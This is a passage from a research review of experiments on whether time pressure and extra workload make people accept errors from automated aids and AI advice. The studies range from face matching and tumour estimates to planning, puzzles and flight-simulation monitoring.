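Hua and colleagues ran the most detailed test of whether people follow machine outputs. They recruited 129 US residents online and showed each of them 78 pairs of unfamiliar faces, half of which showed the same person. Each participant saw 26 pairs for 2 seconds, 26 for 5 seconds and 26 for 10 seconds. In earlier studies, people without a time limit had typically taken 5 to 6 seconds to decide whether two faces matched, so only the 2-second limit was clearly shorter than the time people would choose to take.

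After the faces disappeared, participants said whether the pair showed one person or two, and how sure they were. They then saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system and gave a final answer, with no time limit. The system was right on 92.3 per cent of pairs, and the instructions gave this figure. It made two errors in each block of 26 pairs, one on a matching pair and one on a non-matching pair. To make these errors realistic, Hua and colleagues chose pairs that a real face-recognition program had placed close to the borderline between a match and a non-match.

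The faces were not shown again, so participants could not check the system's answer against the images and could only weigh it against their memory and how confident they felt. The experiment therefore measures whether people followed the system's answer, not whether they would check it. Their situation resembles that of an analyst who has glanced at an image, closed it, and then sees the machine's label in a draft report.

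The table below shows the results by viewing time. The accuracy of first answers and the last row were calculated from the averages that Hua and colleagues report.

| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the advice | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Right after the advice | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Answers changed | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |
| Answers changed, as a share of wrong first answers | 48% | 49% | 46% |

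The advice helped in every condition and helped most at 2 seconds, where it added 14.8 points compared with 12.2 at 10 seconds. This difference was statistically significant, as was the difference in changed answers between 2 and 10 seconds. Participants still scored well below the 92.3 per cent they would have reached by always accepting the system's answer. They kept their own answer in roughly half of the cases where they disagreed with the system.

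People can change more answers under time pressure without becoming more willing to follow the system. For example, a person might switch to the system's answer in 46 per cent of disagreements, however long they see the image. With a shorter look, they make more mistakes, so their answers differ from the system's more often and they change more of them. Hua and colleagues also note that participants had more opportunity to change their answers under pressure because their first answers were less accurate.

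The last row of the table gives a rough estimate of how much of the rise in changed answers came from participants having more mistakes to correct. The system was right on 24 of every 26 pairs, so the number of disagreements was close to the number of wrong first answers. At 2 seconds, 37.2 per cent of first answers were wrong. If participants had switched to the system's answer in the same fraction of disagreements as at 10 seconds, they would have changed about 17.0 per cent of their answers. They actually changed 17.7 per cent, up from 14.8 per cent at 10 seconds, so the additional mistakes account for about three-quarters of the rise. The switch fraction, which counts only disagreements, hardly changed.

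Participants changed their answers more often when they were unsure. When the system was right, they changed 30 per cent of the answers they had called guesses but only 6.7 per cent of those they had called definite. Deferring to the system when unsure is sensible if the system is usually right. But it offers no protection when the image is difficult for both the person and the system, and the experimenters had put the system's errors on such images.

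On the pairs the system got wrong, accuracy fell after the advice in all three conditions because people gave up correct answers. It fell by 44.4 per cent of its starting value at 2 seconds, 45.3 per cent at 5 seconds and 31.1 per cent at 10 seconds. The amplification claim predicts this pattern, but it was not statistically significant. Hua and colleagues had expected an increase and conclude that they did not find one, but they note that two errors per condition left little chance to detect it.

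There was little evidence to go on. The 129 participants made 774 decisions on pairs where the system was wrong, and in 138 of these they abandoned a correct answer. Combining that number with the percentages above suggests that their initial answers were correct in a little under half of the cases, or about 115 times per condition. The difference between 31 and 44 per cent then amounts to about 15 decisions at most. If each decision counted as independent, an experiment would need around 215 correct initial answers per condition, nearly twice as many as this one had, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of that size.

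Whether time pressure increases overreliance also depends on how overreliance is defined. Across first and final answers combined, people were less accurate under greater pressure on the pairs that the system got wrong. The traditional definition counts every uncorrected wrong output as overreliance, so by that count hurried people did accept more errors. But many of them had already made the same mistake before they saw the advice, which confirmed the error but did not cause it. The traditional count is therefore relevant to how many wrong identifications reach a report, but misleading about whether pressure makes people defer to machines.

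Hua and colleagues also report an earlier attempt with a different set of faces. The results pointed the same way but were not significant, despite a large sample. Participants did unexpectedly well without help, so the researchers suspected that the faces were too easy and chose harder ones for the main experiment. Their explanation agrees with what Tunstall and Rice found for easy targets. The significant result therefore comes from the second of two attempts.

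### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, but Emely Rosbach and her colleagues tested 25 pathologists, 2 trainee pathologists and 1 other member of pathology staff on a version of their own job. More than half had over 15 years of experience. The team has published three analyses of this experiment, so their results are not independent.

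The task was to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Pathologists routinely do this by eye, because some genetic tests work only if the sample contains enough tumour. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the procedure. Each participant judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working cell detector that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on many of the others.

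A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round. The researchers had calculated that just entering an estimate would take about seven seconds, and pilot participants found a seven-second timer too fast. Ten seconds was the fastest pilot participant's average time per image. The screen blurred the tissue three-quarters of the way through the countdown, but participants could still enter an answer after time ran out.

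Without the AI, the average estimate was 13.6 percentage points from the correct value with no countdown and 15.3 points with one. With the AI, the figures were 11.7 and 12.2. The AI seemed to offset most of the accuracy lost under the countdown, but the interaction between the AI and the countdown was not significant.

To measure following, Rosbach and colleagues compared how far each person moved from their own earlier estimate with how far they remained from the AI's:

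*reliance = distance from own estimate ÷ (distance from own estimate + distance from AI's estimate)*

A value of 0 means the person kept their own estimate, and 1 means they adopted the AI's. The average rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) analyse the same 560 assisted estimates with a statistical model that predicts the final estimate from the person's earlier estimate and the AI's. Under time pressure, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the person's earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

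These figures are less clear evidence of deference than they appear, because the two rounds were two weeks apart and people do not give exactly the same estimate twice. Suppose a pathologist estimates 30 per cent in the first round and 40 per cent in the second, ignoring the AI's estimate of 50 per cent. The second estimate is 10 points from the first and 10 points from the AI's, so the formula gives a reliance of 0.5 when the true value is 0.

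Hurried estimates are probably less consistent as well as less accurate. If so, the measure would rise under a countdown even if people paid no more attention to the AI. The statistical model has the same weakness, because a less stable first estimate predicts the final one less well. The face experiment had a similar problem, since worse first answers produced more changes. Inconsistency may explain only part of the increase, and an experiment that collected both estimates in the same sitting would help show how much.

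In the companion paper, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) examined how often people accepted the AI's errors. They classified each estimate as above or below 25 per cent, the level needed for one kind of DNA sequencing, and counted the cases in which a person was correct alone but switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong answer from the AI. There were 19 such cases among 280 estimates without the countdown and 19 among 280 with it, about 7 per cent each time. In another 29 cases, across both conditions, the AI led someone from a wrong answer to a correct one.

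The counts are identical, but the rates may differ. Pathologists could be misled only on images where they were right and the AI was wrong, and the 280 estimates include all the other images too. If hurried pathologists were right less often to begin with, they had fewer chances to be misled, and 19 cases would represent a higher rate. The numbers are also too small to rule out a moderate rise.

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. The final estimate was on average 19.4 points from the correct value in the 19 cases without a countdown, and 27.8 points away in the 19 cases with one. But the individual cases varied so much that, if they were independent, the standard error of this 8.4-point difference would be about 6 points, so chance could easily have produced it. The claim about severity is a reasonable hypothesis to test in a larger experiment,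 but it is not yet established.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* reports that pathologists tended to stay closer to the AI's estimate when it was near their own earlier one, even when both were wrong. The paper treats this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with one's existing beliefs. The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen the link, but it weakened, with the coefficient falling from 0.65 to 0.56. They suggest that hurried people may accept the AI's answer largely regardless of whether it agrees with their own. If so, an analyst's prior opinion would give less protection against a surprising machine error when time is short. Less consistent first estimates could also weaken the link.

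Experience seems to have mattered more than the countdown. In the 2026 analysis, reliance fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-level scale of experience, or 0.18 between people with under 5 years in the field and those with over 15. The countdown changed reliance by about 0.06. Only two participants were in the least experienced group, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about applying results from online volunteers to veteran analysts.

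The countdown differs from the pressure pathologists normally face. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory's deadlines come from the number of specimens waiting, not from a time limit on each one. A pathologist with a pile of samples can spend 5 seconds on an easy image and a minute on a hard one. With a fixed limit on each image, the pathologist can't save time for the outputs that most need checking.

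### Less searching, more following and more accepted errors

The strongest evidence is that people search less under time pressure. Hurried people in the luggage experiment stopped earlier on bags where they had found nothing, and Rieger and Manzey again saw shorter searches in the medical task. Having an aid also shortened searches, but in the luggage experiment the aid's effect was no larger under time pressure. An imagery analyst who searches less is likely to make omission errors, such as missing a vehicle that the detector also missed.

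Whether people follow the aid more when they have less time depends on the experiment and the measure. Rice and colleagues found a clear increase, Rieger and colleagues found none in the luggage task, and the increases among face matchers and pathologists were small. The results may differ partly because some time limits were tighter than others. Two seconds is well under the usual time for comparing faces. Five seconds is enough to find most weapons but not to clear most bags, and ten seconds was a normal pace for the fastest pathologist in the pilot. If people change their method only when working faster is no longer enough, several of these deadlines may have been too long to make them do so.

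If people accepted more of an aid's errors under time pressure, that would be the most direct support for amplification, but this result has the least evidence. Neither Hua and colleagues nor Rosbach and colleagues found a significant rise in the number of correct answers that people gave up for wrong advice. Both studies had too few cases to rule out a rise, which is the usual problem when an aid is accurate. If an aid errs on 8 per cent of images and people would have been right on half of those, an experimenter has to show 25 images, on average, for each chance to observe overreliance.

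The tasks also leave out much of what an analyst would call checking. The face matchers could not look again, and the luggage screeners had only the X-ray. The pathologists could display the AI's cell detections on the tissue, which is closer to a real check, but the image blurred after seven and a half seconds. None could open an archive or consult an independent source. Experiments with deadlines of a few seconds can show how people cut short a look at an image, but not whether someone with ten minutes and a full queue would skip a three-minute search for older images.

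## Experiments on planning and advice under a deadline

Software often gives an analyst a proposal, such as a plan, a choice between two drones or an answer to a question, instead of a marked-up picture. The numbers, rules or text needed to check the proposal are usually already on the screen, so checking means working through the problem again. Most experiments on such tasks allow between 12 seconds and half an hour, so participants often have time to check if they choose to. Some experimenters have also changed how the software presents its advice to see whether people would catch more of its errors.

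### New orders with 90 seconds left

In the missile-planning experiment that Boussemart and colleagues ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, participants assigned missiles to missions. Each missile needed the right navigation equipment and warhead for its mission. Participants also tried to cover the most important missions and use the missiles most likely to hit. They could ask the software for a plan, which always met the equipment and warhead requirements but was usually not the best available. Eighteen people took part, most of them students, but software faults meant that only 16 produced usable data.

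Each participant planned two strikes. For one they had five minutes, which pilot participants had found comfortable. For the other, new orders reversed the priorities of the missions three and a half minutes into the five, leaving 90 seconds to plan again. In this version, the odds of a participant calling the software more often were twice as high (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Doubling the odds would, for example, turn a 40 per cent chance into 57 per cent. The quality of the plans did not differ significantly. The three sequences of mouse actions that made up about 85 per cent of what participants did also did not differ significantly, so the researchers found no measurable change of strategy.

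The new orders shortened the time and also gave participants a second problem to solve. Someone who asks the software for help once per plan would call it twice in this version and once in the other, even without feeling any pressure. Boussemart and colleagues found that calls were equally common in the first three and a half minutes of both versions, which suggests that neither scenario was harder to begin with. Ruling out the effect of planning twice would require another group that received the new orders with plenty of time left.

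Calling a tool more often also doesn't mean failing to check it. A call produces a plan, which the person may then inspect, change or accept as it is. The participant with the best score in the hurried version called the software after the new orders arrived, then changed the assignment of a pair of missiles. A count of calls would record this as heavier use of automation, although the participant had plainly reviewed the result. The software never broke the fixed requirements, so participants had no errors of that kind to catch or miss. The experiment suggests that people turn to a tool when time is short, but it can't show whether they check its output.

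### Advice before or after one's own answer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people accepted bad advice. Participants recruited online played doctors treating sick aliens. Each screen listed the alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines, and the participant chose one of five medicines. Some rules had an intermediate step, in which the observed symptoms implied another symptom that called for a medicine.

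An AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20 per cent, and a wrong one 20 per cent. It named an intermediate symptom as its reason. Participants could check any recommendation by following the rules. They scored 1 point for the best medicine, half a point for the second-best and nothing for a wrong one, so always following the AI would have scored 0.70 points on average.

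Some participants saw the AI's advice together with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. For a third group, each puzzle was randomly assigned to have advice from the start, advice after a first answer, or no advice. A smaller group had no AI. Participants under time pressure saw one clock counting down the shift and another counting down 60 seconds for each alien. The second clock turned orange, then red, and then went below zero, but nothing forced participants to answer.

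In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without the clocks. Those who saw the advice first accepted 51 per cent of wrong or second-best recommendations without the clocks and 56 per cent with them, but the difference was not statistically significant. The design was flawed because people who had worked against the clock kept up the pace after it disappeared, much as the students in Rice and colleagues' study kept following their aid after the deadline was removed.

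Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 316 people each worked one 20-minute shift, either with or without the clocks.

| | Score, no clocks | Score, clocks | Seconds per puzzle, no clocks | Seconds per puzzle, clocks | Overreliance, no clocks | Overreliance, clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
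| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

Among people who saw the advice first, overreliance rose by 18 percentage points, a significant increase, while their scores hardly fell.

Some of the 18 points may reflect ordinary mistakes that people would have made without the AI. Swaroop and colleagues used the traditional count, which includes cases where the person would have chosen the same medicine alone, and unaided scores fell by 15 points under time pressure. In a yes-or-no task, every ordinary mistake on an item the machine got wrong would match the machine's answer, leaving only about 3 points for amplification. With five medicines to choose from, a person who goes wrong alone will often pick a different one from the AI. If the two matched half the time, ordinary mistakes would explain 7 or 8 of the 18 points and amplification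 about 10. This estimate is rough because only about 20 people worked without the AI in each condition. The result is still stronger evidence for amplification than anything from the image experiments, where the number of accepted errors never rose significantly.

Under time pressure, people who answered before seeing the advice accepted 44 per cent of bad recommendations, compared with 59 per cent among people who saw the advice first, a significant difference. The evidence that answering first reduced the effect of time pressure is weaker. Overreliance rose by 8 points in the group that answered first and by 18 in the other group, but the standard error of the difference between those rises is about 9 points.

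### Whether early overreliance predicts later behaviour

Some people accepted far more bad advice than others, and the difference lasted. Swaroop and colleagues ranked participants by overreliance and split them into halves. In the second experiment, a person's half in the first ten minutes predicted their half in the next ten, both with and without the clocks. The reported statistics imply that roughly two-thirds of people stayed in the same half, compared with the one-half expected by chance. A supervisor who used a short test with planted errors to decide which analysts needed help would do better than guessing, but would still misjudge about one in three.

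Such a test might have to include time pressure. In the first experiment, people's behaviour in an opening shift predicted their behaviour in later shifts only if the opening shift had the clocks. The two groups had only 59 and 41 people, so this difference is tentative. Personality questionnaires could not replace the test, because neither the five standard personality traits nor a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking significantly predicted overreliance.

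Only the less reliant half of participants scored higher than both the AI and the participants who worked without it. This is partly true by definition, since matching bad advice lowers the score. But the pattern largely held when the researchers sorted people by their reliance in the first ten minutes and scored them on the second ten.

### A time limit or a fine

Pressure can also come from the cost of being wrong. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, compared this with a time limit. About 300 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people are right only 55 per cent of the time. They gave an answer, saw an AI's verdict and answered again. The researchers chose the reviews so that the verdict was right exactly half the time. Each worker judged eight reviews under each of three arrangements:

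- a bonus of 50 cents for every correct answer;
- the same bonus, with 80 cents deducted for every wrong answer;
- the same bonus, but only for correct answers within 30 seconds.

One group saw only the verdict. A second group also saw highlighting on the words in the review that had influenced it, and a third read a justification written by ChatGPT, which could generate an equally good justification for either verdict.

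The time limit had the worst effect on people who read the justifications. Under the limit, they switched to the AI's answer less often when it was right and their first answer was wrong, and more often when it was wrong and their first answer was right. These results fit better with a loss of judgement about which advice to take than with greater reliance on the AI, which would have made people switch more often in both cases. Guo and colleagues treat the two as separate faults. Haduong and Smith conclude that hurried people relied more on the AI, and one worker reported doing so.

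Workers averaged about 20 seconds per review with the time limit and about 30 without it. They left a third of the allowed time unused, so they were rushing more than the deadline required.

The fine, by contrast, slowed workers down. They took 40 per cent longer over their first answer and 10 per cent longer over the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Without explanations, they were also slightly less likely to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong. The cost-benefit rule for checking may explain why the extra time didn't help much. The fine raised the loss from a missed error, but a longer look has little chance of finding one if people can barely recognise a fake review.

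Higher stakes helped when participants had a workable way to check the advice. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, let people verify a recommendation with a calculator for a small financial penalty. When a mistake would lose them more money, they verified more often and rejected more of the wrong recommendations. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) also reports that putting money at stake made people with AI advice more accurate and, in one experiment, made them ask for the advice much less often. An organisation could therefore counter some of the effect of a backlog by making errors matter more to analysts, provided they have a way to find them.

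### Studies that take the effect for granted

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Participants played drone operators deciding whether to attack a group of enemies. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. In the rest, attacking would endanger civilians or infrastructure, but holding back might endanger allied troops. Participants had 15 seconds in some blocks and 4 in others. In some blocks, an AI gave a recommendation after they had reviewed the scenario. After seeing the outcome, they rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100.

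The researchers expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI, but they report that neither the time limit nor the AI affected how often participants attacked. In the morally difficult scenarios, participants attacked about 60 per cent of the time. Their average feeling of responsibility fell from 75 to 69 with the AI and from 73 to 71 with the shorter time limit.

Salatino and colleagues read the second fall as support for the idea that time pressure can lead to overreliance. But a rating of responsibility doesn't measure reliance, and people given 4 seconds could feel less responsible simply because they had no time to think. The attack rate is also a poor measure of reliance, because if the AI advised attacking in some scenarios and holding back in others, participants could follow it much more closely without attacking more often overall. The paper doesn't report how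 often participants agreed with bad recommendations at each time limit, which would be more informative.

*Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a new measure of how much people rely on AI and tests it on people building web applications with any AI tools they like. Twenty people have one hour and 20 have four. The designers argue that robust evidence shows time pressure increases reliance, so the measure passes if it gives the one-hour group higher scores. The evidence they cite includes Haduong and Smith, whose hurried workers took up correct advice less often. Higher scores in the one-hour group would fit the claim that time pressure increases reliance, but the test could not count against it, because lower scores would discredit the measure instead.

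### Asking for the person's judgement first

The experiments are also relevant to designers who want to reduce overreliance, for example by hiding the machine output until the analyst has given an answer.

In the alien experiment, answering before seeing the advice took hardly any extra time when people were unhurried (79 seconds per puzzle compared with 76). Under pressure the gap grew to 14 seconds, because people who saw the advice first could speed up far more. At those speeds, a person could complete about 29 puzzles in a 20-minute shift if they saw the advice first, and about 22 if they answered first. Seeing the advice first would earn them about 22 points instead of 17, but they would also accept about 7 bad recommendations instead of 4. The points already count a wrong answer as worth nothing, so answering first is better only if each of the 3 extra bad recommendations does further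 harm worth more than about 1.7 points. Misidentifying a target might well do that much harm, but mislabelling a shed in an archive probably would not.

Having people answer before they see the machine's advice would take less time if it were done only where it helps. In the mixture group under time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues found that answering first raised the more reliant half's accuracy on hard puzzles from 55 to 70 per cent. On easy puzzles it only slowed them down, and the less reliant half were about as accurate either way. The researchers looked for these patterns after the fact, so another experiment would need to confirm them. The mixture produced the highest overreliance in the first experiment, but under time pressure in the second it did as well as always answering first.

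The effect of the remedy may depend on which step the deadline cuts short. Cao and colleagues, cited by Swaroop and colleagues, found that giving people less time to look before their first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the advice, while giving them less time to reconsider after the advice usually reduced it. People rushed at the second step may therefore keep their first answer even when the advice is right. In the luggage experiments, however, advice that came after the inspection protected accuracy under time pressure.

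For longer analytical work, asking people to start alone can backfire. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 people play members of a city council. A company that had contaminated the town's water was offering a settlement, and participants wrote essays recommending whether to accept it, based on seven documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy. They had either 10 or 30 minutes; pilot participants without a limit had taken 20 on average. A chatbot based on GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, could answer questions about the documents. The essays earned points mainly for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about whether a source was trustworthy.

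| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who started alone and got the chatbot at the end wrote the worst essays. They had it for only 3 minutes and 20 seconds, and 38 per cent of them said they could not make good use of it. With 30 minutes, the order reversed. No single difference between the 30-minute groups was significant, but the reversal as a whole was. In the 30-minute condition, people who got the chatbot at the end also wrote less one-sided essays than those who never had it. Several who had argued only against the settlement added arguments in favour that the chatbot had also given.

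More time made little difference for people who had the chatbot from the start. The 30-minute groups made only 0.28 more arguments of their own than the 10-minute groups with early access, and 0.07 more with constant access. The increase was about 2 among people who started alone or never had the chatbot. Those who had it from the start also opened few additional documents while writing, even with 30 minutes. Extending deadlines might therefore not restore checking, because analysts who begin from a machine-written draft may not return to the sources.

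The experiment is only indirect evidence about overreliance. Zhi and colleagues never saw the chatbot misrepresent a document in their tests, so participants had few errors to catch and little reason to look for them. Analysts may not notice when they rely too heavily on a draft, since participants rated their own critical thinking about the same in every condition.

### Showing the aid's reasoning

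If an aid shows how it reached its recommendation, people should be able to check it faster and more easily meet a short deadline. A group at the University of Western Australia has tested this in a series of experiments in which people choose between two uninhabited vehicles for a mission. In the task, described in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), each vehicle has a travel time, a fuel consumption and a risk of discovery, and each of these has a percentage weight. Symbols on a map show conditions, such as rain, that change a vehicle's figures if they touch its path. The aid recommends one vehicle but is sometimes wrong because it overlooks a symbol or miscalculates its effect.

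The fuller display adds bar charts of the aid's calculations, with a symbol above each bar for every condition included in the calculation. If there is rain on the vehicle's path but no rain symbol above the bar, the calculation has left out the rain. Participants can find such an error by comparing two parts of the screen, without doing the calculations themselves.

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024), gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an automated aid's recommendation. With 12 seconds, people used the aid less accurately and reported a higher workload. According to Salatino and colleagues' summary of the experiment, they also detected fewer of the aid's errors. A more transparent display improved accuracy but did not offset the effect of the shorter time limit. Everyone had the aid's advice,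 so the experiment cannot separate amplification from a general loss of accuracy. It does show that checking suffers when time is halved, even if the check is designed to be quick.

The display is also of limited use for catching errors, because its benefit comes mainly from helping people accept correct advice. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of six experiments with the task. With the fuller display, people accepted more of the correct recommendations and decided faster, but they did not reject more of the wrong ones, and they became more inclined to agree with the aid in general. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) found much the same when comparing an aid that was right 65 per cent of the time with one that was right 90 per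 cent of the time. Showing more of the calculation stopped people from rejecting good advice from the less reliable aid, but not from accepting bad advice from the more reliable one. An analyst with an accurate detector is in the second situation.

In the experiment with the calculator, Loft and colleagues found that people shown more of the aid's reasoning verified its recommendations less often. They may have treated the displayed calculation as a check that someone had already done. If so, the display saves time partly because analysts skip their own check.

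Letting participants decide for each mission whether to see the fuller display did not help either. They asked for it only 41 per cent of the time. They asked more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when a mistake would lose them more money, and they were no better at using the advice. In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, labels showing whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident had no overall benefit. People rejected more wrong advice when the aid was less confident, but they also rejected more correct advice.

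Work on language models suggests that the kind of supporting information affects how much people rely on a model's answers. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations could make people rely more on the answers, while links to sources helped them reject wrong ones. A source lets readers check an answer against something independent of the model, whereas an explanation comes from the same system that made the error. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers about equally accurately with each kind of supporting information, but those given information from a language model accepted more answers. Opening a source takes longer than reading an explanation, so hurried analysts may skip the more useful of the two.

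### Forcing a pause

Software could also block answers for a few seconds or delay its advice. Designers call interventions that interrupt quick acceptance *cognitive forcing functions*. Asking for the person's judgement first is one of them, but a pause only requires waiting. Haduong and Smith cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which delaying the AI's advice made people less likely to give too much weight to the first information they saw.

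An analyst with ten minutes to check 60 detections has ten seconds for each, so a compulsory ten-second pause on every one would use up all the time. Such a pause is possible only if analysts can work during it or the software applies it to only a few outputs. Suitable outputs would resemble the hard puzzles on which answering first helped the more reliant participants. The software would then have to recognise the hard cases, but it may make its worst errors with high confidence.

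A pause makes more sense where people rush more than they need to. The workers who finished hotel reviews in 20 of their 30 seconds could have waited several seconds without exceeding the limit, and Haduong and Smith suggest that slowing them down would help. But workers facing a fine slowed down voluntarily and were no more accurate. A pause can help only if people use it to examine something that could reveal the error. None of these experiments tested a pause alone under a deadline, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the other two remedies.

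Forcing functions have had mixed results even without a deadline. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which asking people to consider why the AI might be wrong reduced overreliance, but people found the most effective versions the most frustrating. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which none of three forcing functions reduced bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They failed especially with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

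People under pressure may also bypass an intervention they dislike, or drop it if it is voluntary. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) interviewed participants in hackathons, events where teams build software to a short deadline. Some preferred to have AI write code in small pieces that they could review, but when time ran short they accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny. These are a few people's recollections, and the study did not count the errors they missed, but they suggest that a team relying on voluntary pauses would skip them when it is busiest.

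## Experiments that add tasks or extra work

An analyst may have enough time for each machine output and still not check it, because other work takes up their attention. Researchers have recreated this in the laboratory by giving people extra tasks or more objects to control. Others have interrupted people in the middle of a check, kept them awake overnight, or made rejecting an output more work than accepting it. Some of these experiments found large effects and others found none.

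### Watching gauges while flying

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people operated a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. In the first, participants simultaneously used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the main ones at a set level, and supervised software that monitored four gauges for faults. In the second, participants only supervised the software.

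*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the three-job experiment, with 24 participants. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the gauges shifted away from its normal position. The software usually detected the fault, lit a red warning and corrected it within 4 seconds. When the software missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to spot the shift and press a key. Overlooking such a fault is an omission error.

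For half of the participants, the software's reliability stayed constant, at 14 of every 16 faults caught for some and 9 of every 16 for the rest. For the other half, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers expected constant reliability to make people complacent, because they thought people form a view of a device when they first use it and stop revising that view if the device always behaves the same way.

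Both groups had detected faults well while practising all three tasks by hand. Forty minutes after the software took over the gauges, the group whose software changed in reliability was catching more than 80 per cent of its failures, while the detection rate of the group whose software had constant reliability stayed low. The difference was significant in every ten-minute block except the first. When supervising the software was the only job, people caught its failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability changed.

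These results come close to the four-condition test for amplification. People with three tasks and no aid detected faults well, as did people with an aid and no other tasks. People detected faults poorly only when they had both the aid and the other tasks, and the aid's reliability was constant. A general loss of accuracy under load would not produce that pattern. The unaided comparison is weak because it comes from ten minutes of practice at the start, before anyone could become tired or bored.

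The constant-reliability group also seems to have had attention to spare, since the other group caught far more failures without doing measurably worse at tracking or fuel management. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the attention model, in which people neglect the automated task because the manual ones take all their attention. The extra tasks may instead have given people a reason to stop watching the gauges, and the software's steady performance gave them no reason to resume.

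Participants also neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions. The experimenters had told everyone to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks because the gauges would be automated, but also that the software was not completely reliable and needed supervision. An analyst whose supervisor says "let the detector handle the vehicles and concentrate on the report" has received a similar instruction.

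In the last 20 minutes, the software stopped catching any faults. The constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group. As in Rice and colleagues' two-session experiment, people kept up a habit that no longer suited the conditions.

People whose software missed 7 faults in every 16 were as complacent as those whose software missed only 2. With about six people at each level, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Singh, Tiwari and Singh did find one in a larger experiment, which gave 120 non-pilots a similar simulation with low, moderate or high reliability. Constant high reliability made participants more complacent. When the software was highly reliable, they also rated their workload lower as the sessions went on. People with several tasks can therefore feel that the work is getting easier while they miss more of the machine's failures.

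A companion experiment in the 1992 report suggests that people supervise some automated tasks worse than others. Each participant handed one of the three tasks to software, which occasionally did it slightly badly, and kept doing the other two. When asked afterwards what they had noticed, participants reported 50 per cent of the lapses in tracking, 40 per cent in gauge monitoring and 25 per cent in the complicated fuel task. These figures depend on memory as well as attention, because the experimenters deliberately didn't ask after every block.

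### A command post with a compromised system

Unlike pilots in a simulator, military analysts may have reason to distrust their software, because an enemy can tamper with their data. In *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, a master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, Daly (2002) asked whether busy people keep using a system after learning that someone may have corrupted it.

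The 40 participants were military graduate students, ranked from second lieutenant to major, and officer cadets from a nearby university. They played weapons directors aboard a radar aircraft near Malta, sending fighters to intercept enemy planes and attack enemy bases. Directing an aircraft by hand took at least three mouse clicks and careful positioning. The software also recommended moves, which participants could accept one at a time with a single click or all at once with a single menu command.

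Each session lasted about two hours. Participants did two 15-minute practice runs, then filled in a questionnaire rating statements about the software from 1 (disagree very strongly) to 6 (agree very strongly). They then read a briefing for the main exercise. Half read that all systems were running. The other half read that an electronic attack had briefly disabled the system and seemed to have targeted its recommendations, and that tests showed the recommendations had become roughly 15 per cent less effective and reliable.

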